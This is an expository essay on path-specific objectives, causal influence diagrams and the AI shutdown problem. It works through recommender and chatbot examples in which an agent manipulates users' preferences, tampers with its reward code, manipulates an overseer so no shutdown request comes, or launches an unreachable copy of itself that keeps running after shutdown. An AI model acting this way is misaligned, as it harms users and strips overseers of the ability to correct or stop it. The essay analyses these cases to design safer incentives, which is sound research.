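# Indifference rather than protection: why an agent with no incentive to manipulate people may still change their preferences

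## What it means to remove an incentive to manipulate

A path-specific objective is a training goal for an AI agent that counts some effects of the agent's actions and not others. AI safety researchers proposed it for systems that deal with people, because such a system can often raise its score by changing people's tastes, moods, or opinions. Under a path-specific objective, reward gained through such changes does not count, so the agent has no reason to cause them. It has no reason to avoid them either, so it can still change people by accident without affecting its score.

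The usual example is a content recommender, the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees next on social media. Companies typically train these systems to get clicks. One way to get them is to show people what they already like. Another, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to change users until they are more predictable, because a system that can predict what somebody will click on can keep supplying it. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, as long as the training rewards clicks and the posts affect the reader.

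### How a diagram shows an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out when a motive of this kind exists. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else relevant. Arrows show causal influence, except that an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In their diagram of a recommender system, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the resulting opinions influence clicks.

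An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X when influencing X is a means to more utility. The formal definition compares the expected utility of an optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) with what it would be if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision kept its other effects. The agent has the incentive if the two differ for every optimal policy. In symbols, given what the agent observes, $\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$, where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility with X set as d would have set it.

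Suppose a user clicks on an apolitical post 50 per cent of the time and on a political post 40 per cent of the time, but seeing the political post hardens the user's opinions, which raises its click rate to 60 per cent. A recommender that maximises clicks shows the political post. If the user saw the political post but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing the apolitical one, the click rate would be only 40 per cent. The political post gets more clicks than the apolitical one only because it hardens the user's opinions, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over those opinions.

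The diagram is useful because often nobody knows the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. A path is directed if all its arrows point forwards, as in posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The opinions the user held beforehand are not on such a path because no arrow runs from the posts to them, even though the recommender would benefit if they were different.

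If the path is missing, no numbers can produce the incentive. If the path is there, the diagram admits the incentive, which means that some numbers would produce it, though the actual ones might not. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot confirm one or measure its strength. It also assumes that the diagram is correct. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can be a strong assumption, since it is often unclear how to divide a real training setup into nodes, or where a person's beliefs stop and their preferences start. The paper also stresses that an agent may never act on an incentive it has, because it lacks the data, training or capacity.

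Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, apply the test beyond recommenders to any system that learns from human ratings. A person has to see the system's output before rating it, and what the person sees can sway the rating, so there is always a path from the system's behaviour through the person to the reward. Adding a second AI to help the rater spot tricks makes manipulation harder but doesn't remove the path. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear whether current recommenders manipulate anybody.

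The definition deliberately leaves out side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction without any instrumental control incentive being present, so long as utility does not depend on that variable. An agent with no such incentive over a person's opinions does not benefit from changing them, but it may still change them, and quite reliably.

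Everitt and colleagues remove the recommender's incentive by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. In the invented example, the political post now scores 40 and the apolitical one 50, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. They require the model to predict what the original user would click on, without picking up the effect of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train it on how each post would do if the user saw that post alone.

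### Delicate state and the puzzle box

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this kind of repair into a general method. They call the parts of the environment that need it "delicate state". These parts are both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on them can easily have bad results. A person's political beliefs are one example.

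They list several ways for something to be subtle, and only some concern people's minds. There may be no defensible way to rank its possible values, or it may be unethical to write a ranking into a machine, which is how they see users' beliefs and political views. A ranking may exist that one would not trust the designers to describe. The reward may be unenforceable. For example, if the delicate thing is the program that computes the reward, an agent could modify it so that it no longer punishes the modification. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation. Or the designers may choose to keep the agent out of some matter, much as people may ask a judge to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

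Removing the incentive to manipulate deals with deliberate harm. For the result to be safe, Farquhar and colleagues also require stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They give the example of a puzzle box, which is manipulable because it opens easily when pressed in the right spots in the right way, but stable because it stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. They draw a parallel with computing, where making users type the name of what they are about to delete protects well against accidents but not at all against an attacker.

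If people's preferences are stable, like the puzzle box, an agent with no incentive to manipulate them will mostly leave them unharmed. Farquhar and colleagues offer the empirical hypothesis that political beliefs are relatively stable, on the ground that most people manage to think for themselves under influences from many directions. They also concede that anything manipulable is, by definition, unstable under at least some behaviour. An agent could arrive at that behaviour for unrelated reasons. So stability is a matter of degree, and it is much easier to refute with an example than to establish by argument.

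### Using, ignoring, protecting

A path-specific objective trains the agent on the reward each action would bring if the delicate state were held at a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from some default action. Everything else in the world responds to the agent's action as usual. This blocks the causal paths that run through the delicate state, so the agent learns to prefer whatever does best along the remaining paths. The baseline must not depend on what the agent actually does, or the blocked paths would open again.

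An agent can treat a person's preferences in three ways. It can use them as a means, like the recommender that shows the political post because hardened users click more. It can ignore its effects on them. Or it can protect them, counting a change in the person against the clicks it gains. An agent with a path-specific objective ignores its effects. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from protection by saying that measures that penalise an agent for its impact "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence".

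A second invented user shows how ignoring an effect on opinions differs from protecting against it. With their current opinions, this user clicks on political posts 55 per cent of the time and on apolitical posts 50 per cent of the time. As before, political posts harden the user's opinions. A recommender that ignores this effect compares only the scores of 55 and 50, so it shows the political post and the user's opinions harden. A protecting recommender would also subtract a penalty for the hardening, and would show the apolitical post if the penalty were more than 5 points.

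Farquhar and colleagues would rather have an agent with no systematic incentive to shape preferences than one with an incentive to encourage the right ones. The second kind of agent would require someone to take on "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable", which nobody can do, or nobody should.

This seems right as an argument against steering people towards good preferences, but it is less clearly an argument against protecting the preferences they already have. Protection needs a reference point, some account of what the person's preferences would otherwise have been. A path-specific objective also needs one, which is its baseline. If designers can choose a baseline so that the agent ignores changes in preferences, they could in principle penalize the agent when preferences depart from that same baseline, without ranking one set of preferences above another.

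The better argument against protecting preferences is that it would reward an agent for keeping people the same. People change without anyone manipulating them, and Carroll and colleagues observe that many of these changes are good, as when a news recommender leaves somebody better informed. Ward and colleagues note that an agent penalized for every departure from a baseline has a reason to stop a user from developing new interests, so it still has an incentive to influence the user. An agent that ignores its effect on preferences has no incentive to hold people back.

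Carroll and colleagues object that both approaches only move the value judgement into the design choices. If users left to themselves would drift towards more polarised views, designers must decide whether that drift is natural and should serve as the baseline. They must also decide which aspects of a person a system may influence, since some influence is useful. A program that orders maths exercises to help a student learn, for example, works by changing the student's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this objection, listing the decision about what counts as delicate among their method's difficulties and describing it as a complicated ethical choice. Though someone has to make that choice, it still looks smaller than ranking people's preferences.

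### From explosives to preferences

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI that its makers do not fully trust and have rigged with explosives, while a person in another room holds the detonator. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed letting a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off, and adjusting the AI's utility function so that both outcomes have the same expected utility. The AI then gains nothing by tampering. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the approach to agents that learn their values from people and would otherwise have a motive to manipulate what they are taught. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah that an agent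 choose the action that maximises some quantity while ignoring any effect that travels through a chosen channel. If that channel is the source code of the program that gives the agent its reward, for example, the agent has no incentive to rewrite the code. Taylor noted that the result was close to utility indifference. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) extended this to decisions over many steps, in which the delicate and ordinary parts of the world keep affecting each other. They showed that several existing proposals, most of them meant to stop agents from tampering with their own reward, were special cases of the same scheme. They also acknowledged, as earlier work had not, that all of these methods depend on stability. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, cites the diagrams from this work as the way to find out which incentives a system already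 has.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They conclude that an agent that does not try to influence a user's preferences would not be manipulative in that sense, because it lacks the intent. Experts often define manipulation similarly, as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

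In this literature, intent can be defined without reference to anything like a state of mind. One functional definition, from *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), is that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. If another policy would have suited the agent just as well had the outcome been going to happen anyway, the agent caused the outcome on purpose. A recommender would meet this definition if the political post were no longer the better choice once the user's opinions were bound to harden whatever appeared on the screen. Farquhar and colleagues use a simpler rule, that an agent intentionally influences something if it has an incentive to influence it and does so.

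Carroll and colleagues think manipulation is hard to define with or without intent. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed method. Without intent, the definition is too broad. For example, a system trying random actions during training might take a covert, harmful action that its objective happens to reward, but never do so consistently. The researchers would hesitate to call that manipulation.

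Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and some recklessness about how to reach it. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) goes further and defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. In Klenk's example, a website owner uses software that tests several page designs on visitors and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a trick that makes it tedious to cancel a subscription. On Klenk's account, the owner has acted manipulatively without meaning to trick anybody.

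Klenk calls this the indifference criterion. The name invites confusion because it refers to indifference to giving people reasons, while a path-specific agent is indifferent to what happens to their preferences. An agent can easily be indifferent to both. A recommender trained on a path-specific objective still picks posts for the clicks they would get from the user at baseline, regardless of whether they give the user reasons, so by Klenk's standard it could still manipulate people after the designers had blocked the path. Klenk does not, however, count purely accidental influence as manipulation.

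Lawmakers also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The European Union's AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This wording seems to require that the technique be purposeful, but not that the distortion be intended. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as excluding incidental manipulation from the ban under certain conditions.

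Path-specific objectives act on an agent's incentives, so a distinction based on incentives is useful for judging them. From here on, manipulation means influence on a person that serves the agent's objective, and side-effect influence means a change in a person that the agent's action causes but that does not serve its objective. The recommender that showed the first user a political post because users with hardened opinions click more was manipulating that user. The recommender that showed the second user the same post because it matched the user's existing tastes exerted side-effect influence, though both users' opinions hardened.

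## The proof that changes to the person carry no price

The recommender that hardened the second user's opinions compared a score of 55 with a score of 50, and neither score included the hardening. Farquhar and colleagues give a general formula for scores of this kind and prove that an agent trained on them has no instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. The formula also shows that, for a single decision, no amount of harm to those opinions would change the agent's choice.

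### The formula

Farquhar and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part Z, such as the user's opinions, and a robust part S, which is everything else. For a recommender, S might include how often the user visits the site. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward.

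To count some effects of an action and not others, the proof uses a definition that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. It compares an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. Each variable in the diagram depends on the variables with arrows into it. It receives the values that follow from $a$ along the arrows that count, and the values that would have followed from $\bar a$ along the others. The path-specific effect of $a$ is the utility calculated from this mix of values, minus the utility of $\bar a$.

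When the arrows that do not count are the ones leading into Z, the calculation becomes simple. Farquhar and colleagues show that the path-specific objective for an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to a constant. Here $G'$ stands for the arrows that count, and $\varepsilon$ for all the chance events that the model does not explain, which are the same whichever action the agent takes. The policy $\pi$ is the one the agent currently expects to follow at later steps. Fixing it turns a long series of decisions into a single one, which is the case that the theorem about incentives covers. The right-hand side is the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ while the delicate state took the values it would have had after $\bar a$. The constant is the expected utility of the default action.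 It is the same for every candidate action, so it has no effect on which one scores best.

When the apolitical post is the default, this formula gives the first user's political post a score of 40, the same score the redesigned recommender gave it.

Designers have to choose the default and estimate what Z would be under it. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled option is for designers to pick a policy they trust and simulate how Z would develop if the agent followed it. If they cannot do this, they can write down a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, or freeze Z at its present value, which is reasonable when they expect little change. Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends this work and uses inert posts that would not affect the user's opinions as the default. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward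 by trial and error, is the special case where the values for Z come from the agent's own policy, so the formula counts every effect.

No experiment can directly measure a score that covers more than one step. Suppose a post makes the user visit the site more often, and frequent visits both bring in clicks and slowly change the user's opinions. The score includes the extra clicks but not the change in opinions, so the calculation must use the higher number of visits for the clicks and the default number for the opinions, for the same user at the same time. Designers can calculate this in a simulator by rerunning the same user with the same chance events, or estimate it under extra assumptions. Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and others, who infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour under assumptions that Carey considers natural.

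### Proposition 1

In Proposition 1, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the formula above is correct and that the diagram behind it leaves no instrumental control incentive over Z. They take the diagram of the whole process and, from the present step onwards, delete every arrow to the next delicate state from an action or from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must also be deleted because an action could otherwise affect the user's opinions by changing how often they visit. After these deletions, no directed path runs from the present action to Z, so none runs through Z to a reward. By the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive over Z at any later step.

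The formula follows from the same deletions. In the cut diagram, the agent's actions don't affect Z, so Z takes the values it would have had after the default action.

The last step connects the cut diagram with training. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real process is also optimal for plain utility in the cut one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the cut diagram to determine the agent's incentives, and in that diagram the agent has no incentive to influence Z.

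The arrows out of Z remain, so the agent's reward can still depend on what the user likes, and the agent still learns to show cookery posts to a user who enjoys cookery. It takes those tastes as given, like the weather.

The proof deletes arrows only from the model that defines the score, so real posts still influence the people who read them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an early version of the work on agent incentives, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) write that "there is not much we can do about" the influence of posts on opinions, so they change the recommender's objective instead. Farquhar and colleagues note straight after their proof that the trained policy may still systematically affect Z as a side effect of pursuing something else.

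*MONA* (2025) uses the theorem about paths to analyse a different training method, which rewards each step of a long task only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The paper proves that the agent then has a control incentive over the state its action leads to directly and over the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over all of these. As with path-specific objectives, the later states still depend on what the agent does. But an overseer who looks ahead can refuse to approve a step that would cause damage later, so foreseeable harm can lower the agent's score. The path-specific objective has no comparable way to penalise harm to Z.

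### Harm that never reaches the score

The formula supports a stronger conclusion than the remark about side effects, although Farquhar and colleagues do not draw it themselves. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, and let $U(a, z)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the user is in state $z$. A path-blocked agent, meaning one trained on the path-specific objective, chooses the action with the highest value of

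$$J(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right].$$

The user's real state after action $a$ is $Z_a$. For any action other than the default, $Z_a$ does not appear in $J(a)$ or in the score of any other action. If $a$ did more damage to the user and everything else stayed the same, every score would therefore be unchanged. The agent would choose the same action, however large the added damage.

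It follows that if $a$ beats every other action by a thousandth of a click, the agent takes $a$, whatever it does to the user. The agent gives harm to Z a weight of zero, so any gain along an open path outweighs any harm to Z, whereas in an ordinary trade-off a large enough harm would outweigh a small gain. Improvements to Z also have a weight of zero, so an action scores no higher for leaving the user calmer or better informed.

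Adding a penalty to the reward when users end up angry or isolated does not fix this if the penalty depends on Z, the delicate state. The path-specific objective evaluates the whole reward with Z at its baseline, so a penalty that is simply subtracted from the clicks is the same for every action and cannot change which action scores highest. A penalty on changes to Z works only if designers keep it out of the part of the objective that they block.

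Blocking can also remove a protection that an ordinary recommender has by accident. If a post upsets people so much that they leave the site, a recommender trained on actual clicks loses clicks by showing it and will tend to learn not to. Because that loss reaches the reward through the user's state of mind, a path-blocked recommender's objective leaves it out, along with any clicks gained by making someone more predictable.

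The default action is the exception, because its effect on the user, $Z_{\bar a}$, enters the score of every action. A harmful default can therefore change what the agent chooses, but the agent would not necessarily avoid the harm. If the default makes users more predictable, the objective treats that predictable state as their natural one, and the agent makes recommendations to suit it.

When the agent makes several decisions in a row, the harm affects later scores. If designers freeze Z at its present value each time the agent chooses, the agent starts its next choice from the changed opinions and adapts to them. But no later score counts against the action that changed them, because that action is already in the past. The agent chose that action using a forecast that assumed the user's opinions would not change, so the forecast could be wrong about the clicks as well.

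Path-blocked agents may still do little harm in practice. If none of the available actions is bad for the user, giving harm a weight of zero does no damage. But the derivation shows that the objective itself places no limit on side-effect influence, so any limit has to come from elsewhere. In Farquhar and colleagues' account, it comes from stability.

### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs for AI agents, invented an example of a recommender that benefits from blocking. The recommender chooses five posts at once for a user to see in order. Each post ends with a link to the next one, and the user either clicks it or leaves the site. The chance of a click on a cat post is always 0.5. The chance of a click on the first panda post is only 0.4, but a user who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they always click on later panda posts.

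A user clicks on each cat post after the first only if they clicked on the one before it. Five cat posts therefore bring an average of $0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5$ clicks, or about 0.97. With five panda posts, 40 per cent of users click on the first and then on all the others, which gives an average of $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$ clicks, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows panda posts.

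Now suppose the default is to show cat posts, which leave the user's feelings about pandas unchanged. A path-blocked recommender scores the panda posts as if the chance of a click stayed at 0.4 throughout. Their score is $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5$, or about 0.66. This is less than the 0.97 for cat posts, so the recommender shows cats. Holtman describes the effect as a kind of short-sightedness that makes the agent put less effort into changing the user's opinion than a click-maximiser would.

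This result depends on Holtman's figure of 0.4 for the chance of a click on the first panda post. If that chance were 0.51 and everything else stayed the same, the panda posts would score 1.005 against 0.969 for the cat posts, with the change of opinion ignored. The path-blocked recommender would then show pandas for a forecast gain of about 0.04 clicks, and just over half of its users would click on the first post and become fond of pandas.

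| Chance of a click on the first panda post | Expected clicks on panda posts, opinion change counted | Expected clicks on panda posts, opinion change ignored | Ordinary agent shows | Path-blocked agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.176 | cats | cats |
| 0.40 | 2.000 | 0.660 | pandas | cats |
| 0.51 | 2.550 | 1.005 | pandas | pandas |

The cat posts bring 0.969 clicks in every row, and mixing the two kinds of post does no better than showing only the better kind. The ordinary agent switches to pandas once the chance of a first click passes about 0.19, and the path-blocked agent switches once it passes 0.5. Blocking therefore changes what users see only when that chance is between those two figures. Above 0.5 both agents show pandas, and users' opinions change just as much with blocking as without it.

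These sums don't depend on the change being harmless. If the posts led people into crash dieting instead of making them fond of pandas, and the chances of a click were the same, the table would be the same. The path-blocked recommender would show the dieting posts to get its 0.04 clicks.

The choice of default can also undo the good result at 0.4. If the designers had taken the panda posts as the default, perhaps because the site already showed them, the baseline user would have had the chance to become fond of pandas. The panda posts would score their full 2.0 and the cat posts 0.97, so the path-blocked recommender would show pandas. It would still have no instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion, since the baseline stays the same whatever it chooses.

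Holtman adds a more basic limit. A recommender can choose only among the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, opinions will change no matter how it chooses.

### The impact incentive

The path-blocked recommender has no instrumental control incentive over opinions at either 0.40 or 0.51, yet it leaves opinions alone at 0.40 and changes them at 0.51. The concept of an instrumental control incentive doesn't capture this difference because it concerns only whether influencing opinions is a means to more clicks.

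Asking about intent does not help either. Under one definition in Carey's thesis, an agent intends to influence a variable if its policy would do no better than some inferior policy after losing only that influence. The ordinary recommender at 0.40 meets this definition because, without its influence on opinions, the panda posts would bring 0.66 clicks, fewer than the cat posts. The path-blocked recommender at 0.51 does not, because its score never included that influence. Carey proves that a diagram admits this kind of intent exactly when it admits an instrumental control incentive, so a path-specific objective removes both.

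Carey then defines an impact incentive, which does not depend on why the agent changes something. It compares a variable W under the agent's policy with the same variable under a baseline policy $\pi'$. The definition uses a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. The agent has an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

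for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the chance events. In other words, no optimal policy leaves W close to where the baseline policy would have left it. (As printed, the definition applies only to variables that the agent's decision cannot affect. That must be a slip, since no such variable could ever meet the condition.)

The definition fits the panda example if the baseline policy is to show cats, and the distance is 1 when the user's feelings about pandas differ from what they would have been under that policy, and 0 otherwise. At 0.40 the path-blocked recommender shows cats, so the distance is zero and there is no impact incentive. At 0.51 its only optimal policy is to show pandas. The distance then averages 0.51 across users, so the recommender has an impact incentive at any threshold below 0.51. Carey describes this case as one where "the persuasive videos are ones that the user prefers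 to click on" even before any change in preferences.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W exactly when W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from W to the utility.

The proof that this condition is necessary has two cases. If W is not downstream of the decision, every policy leaves W the same, so the distance is always zero. If no utility is downstream of the decision, every policy is equally good, so the baseline is optimal too, and its distance from itself is zero. Carey shows that the condition is also sufficient by constructing a model in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the choice is copied along the arrows to both W and the utility. The best choice is 1, so if the baseline always chooses 0, every optimal policy gives W a different value than the baseline does.

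A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on W only if a chain runs from the decision through W to the utility. It admits an impact incentive on W whenever both W and the utility are downstream of the decision, even if they lie on separate branches. Every diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on W therefore also admits an impact incentive on it, but the reverse does not hold. In the redesigned recommender, for example, posts still influence the user's opinions, and they also influence the hypothetical clicks that now determine the reward. No arrow runs from the influenced opinions to those clicks, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions while still admitting an impact incentive.

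The new test is much harder to pass. To rule out an impact incentive on a user's opinions from the diagram alone, designers would need an agent whose decisions either cannot affect those opinions or do not affect its utility. A useful recommender will not usually meet either condition. If it is safe, that must be because of quantities the diagram does not show, such as how weakly it influences opinions or how few popular posts do damage.

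Carey also gives a case, credited to Paul Christiano, in which the presence of an instrumental control incentive depends on how one draws the diagram. Q-learning trains a system to estimate the long-run reward of each available action and then pick the action with the highest estimate. If one draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, its action affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If one draws only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, the next state is not on any path from the action to the estimate, so the change to that state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both drawings, and Carey warns that its harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective. The second diagram still admits an impact incentive on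 the next state, because the action affects both that state and the estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues had called effects of this kind "incentivized side-effects" and left them for later work. Their example is a user whose present view of the world makes them most interested in content that happens to radicalise them. Such a case can also arise because the user's opinions are correlated with something else that the objective still counts. Carey's definition covers the resulting change in both cases.

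The definition measures distance from the baseline, not whether a change is bad, so a reader who becomes better informed may register the same impact as one who becomes radicalised. Someone also has to choose the distance, the threshold and the baseline policy. If the panda posts were the baseline, the path-blocked recommender at 0.51 would have no impact incentive, though it would show the same posts and change the same users' opinions. The size of an impact is also hard to measure, because the definition compares the same person under two policies and only one of them can happen. Carey also uses the impact incentive to analyse penalties that hold an agent close to a baseline, which would lower the agent's score for changing a person.

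## Plans made for a person who has not been influenced

When the chance of a click on the first panda post is 0.51, the path-blocked recommender shows five panda posts and predicts about 1.0 clicks in total. The actual average is 2.55. The prediction is correct for the first post but wrong for every later one, because it assumes the user never becomes fond of pandas.

Holtman's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes designs of this kind as planning in one world and acting in another. The agent looks for the best action in a "planning world" where the posts don't change the user's opinions, then takes that action in the real world, where they do.

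More data would not correct the forecast. Even if the recommender can predict exactly how panda posts change people, its objective makes it score each post as if the user's preferences were still at the baseline.

The forecast can be too high as well as too low. Suppose that 60 per cent of users click on the first of five outrage posts, and that everyone who clicks gets so fed up that they leave the site. A forecast that ignores this change of mood gives 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.130 + 0.078, or about 1.38 clicks per user, but the posts bring only 0.6. Five cat posts would have brought 0.97, so the recommender does worse even by the company's own measure.

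A company can tolerate a bad click forecast. The mismatch matters more when an agent's safety depends on how a person reacts to the agent, such as when that person is supposed to switch it off.

### An overseer with an off switch

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can avoid being switched off by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or by ignoring a request to stop and opening a new chat window.

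Their shutdown problem represents this as a causal influence diagram with a chain of five variables, $D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$. The agent makes a decision $D_1$, such as how to conduct the conversation. The human then makes a request $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down", and the agent responds with a second decision $D_2$. $S$ represents whether the agent has really shut down, where $S=0$ means that it and any subagents (other programs it has created or set to work) have stopped. $U$ is the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt use separate variables for $D_2$ and $S$ because an agent may decide to shut down and fail, for instance when its subagents keep running.

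They then define three conditions:

- The agent is obedient if $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The "do" means that something outside the model sets the request to "shut down", whatever the human would otherwise have said. Obedience therefore covers requests that the human would never in fact have made.
- The human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, given what they know. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$ implies $H=0$, where $pa^H$ is the information the human has and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if the agent shuts down.
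- The agent is cautious if $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Without this condition an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

A human who asks for shutdown every time counts as vigilant, since the definition allows unnecessary requests. But an overseer who has been attentive throughout can fail to count as vigilant if they are mistaken about the agent's plans, because the definition uses an expected utility that depends on what the agent will actually do next.

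Together the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets what shutdown would have given. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

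The guarantee concerns shutdown and the human's overall welfare, and does not rule out other manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Letting the agent continue is still better than stopping it, so a vigilant human need not object.

### Two ways of ignoring the request

An agent that earns reward by running has a reason to prevent the request, and the remedy Carey and Everitt examine first descends from Armstrong's rigged explosives. Under utility indifference, the agent has a normal reward $R^N$ for its task and a shutdown reward $R^S$ for stopping when asked. If the request comes, the agent also gets a compensation payment equal to

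$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0],$$

which makes the two cases worth the same to it. When it makes its first decision, it maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, the normal reward in the case where nobody asks it to stop. In effect it plans as if no such request will come.

Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed, keeps both cases in the plan. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

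$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

The agent prepares both for a world with a shutdown request and for a world without one, and the weight on each stays the same whatever the agent does. Carey and Everitt point out that this is a path-specific objective in which the path from $D_1$ to $H$ is blocked and the human's decision to ask for shutdown is the delicate state.

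Utility indifference and causal indifference can lead to different choices when an agent can create something that outlives it. Suppose the chatbot can launch a copy of itself on a server that nobody can reach, the copy brings 1 extra unit of reward if the conversation goes on, and $R^S$ is a penalty of $k$ if anything is still running after a request to stop. Under utility indifference, the chatbot counts the extra reward but not the penalty, because its plan contains no request, so it launches the copy. If the user then asks it to stop, it does what it can, but the copy keeps running. Under causal indifference, the same launch scores $1 - k$, so the chatbot does not launch the copy for any $k$ above 1.

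Utility indifference also gives an agent no reason to look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown, such as the wire behind the button. It secures obedience only to requests that can occur under the agent's policy, while causal indifference can secure obedience to any request. Causal indifference is the better design, but it still gives the agent no reason to make sure that the human makes a request when they should.

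### A request that never comes

Carey and Everitt show this with a small model, their Example 25, in which both methods fail. The human is equally likely to prefer stopping the agent or letting it continue. Without manipulation, they ask for what they prefer. If the agent manipulates them and they would rather stop it, a coin toss that the agent does not control decides whether they ask it to stop.

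When there is no request, the agent earns 1 for staying on, plus a small extra $\gamma$ if it has manipulated the human. When there is a request, manipulation earns it nothing and it does best by shutting down. For example, $\gamma$ could represent the few extra minutes of conversation that flattery brings from people who do not ask the agent to stop, including those who never meant to ask.

A utility-indifferent agent maximises its reward in the case where it receives no request. In that case, manipulating the human scores $\gamma + 1$ and leaving them alone scores 1, so the agent manipulates. A causally indifferent agent adds a term for the case with a request, but that term is the same whether or not it manipulates, so manipulating still scores $\gamma$ more. Both agents then obey every request they receive.

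| What the human would rather do | Falls for manipulation | Asks for shutdown if left alone | Asks for shutdown if manipulated | Human utility if left alone | Human utility if manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the agent | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | −4 |
| Let it continue | No | No | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Let it continue | Yes | No | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |

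Each row has probability 1/4. The human can expect 3/4 if left alone and −1/4 (the figure Carey and Everitt give) if manipulated. Always shutting down would have given the human 0.

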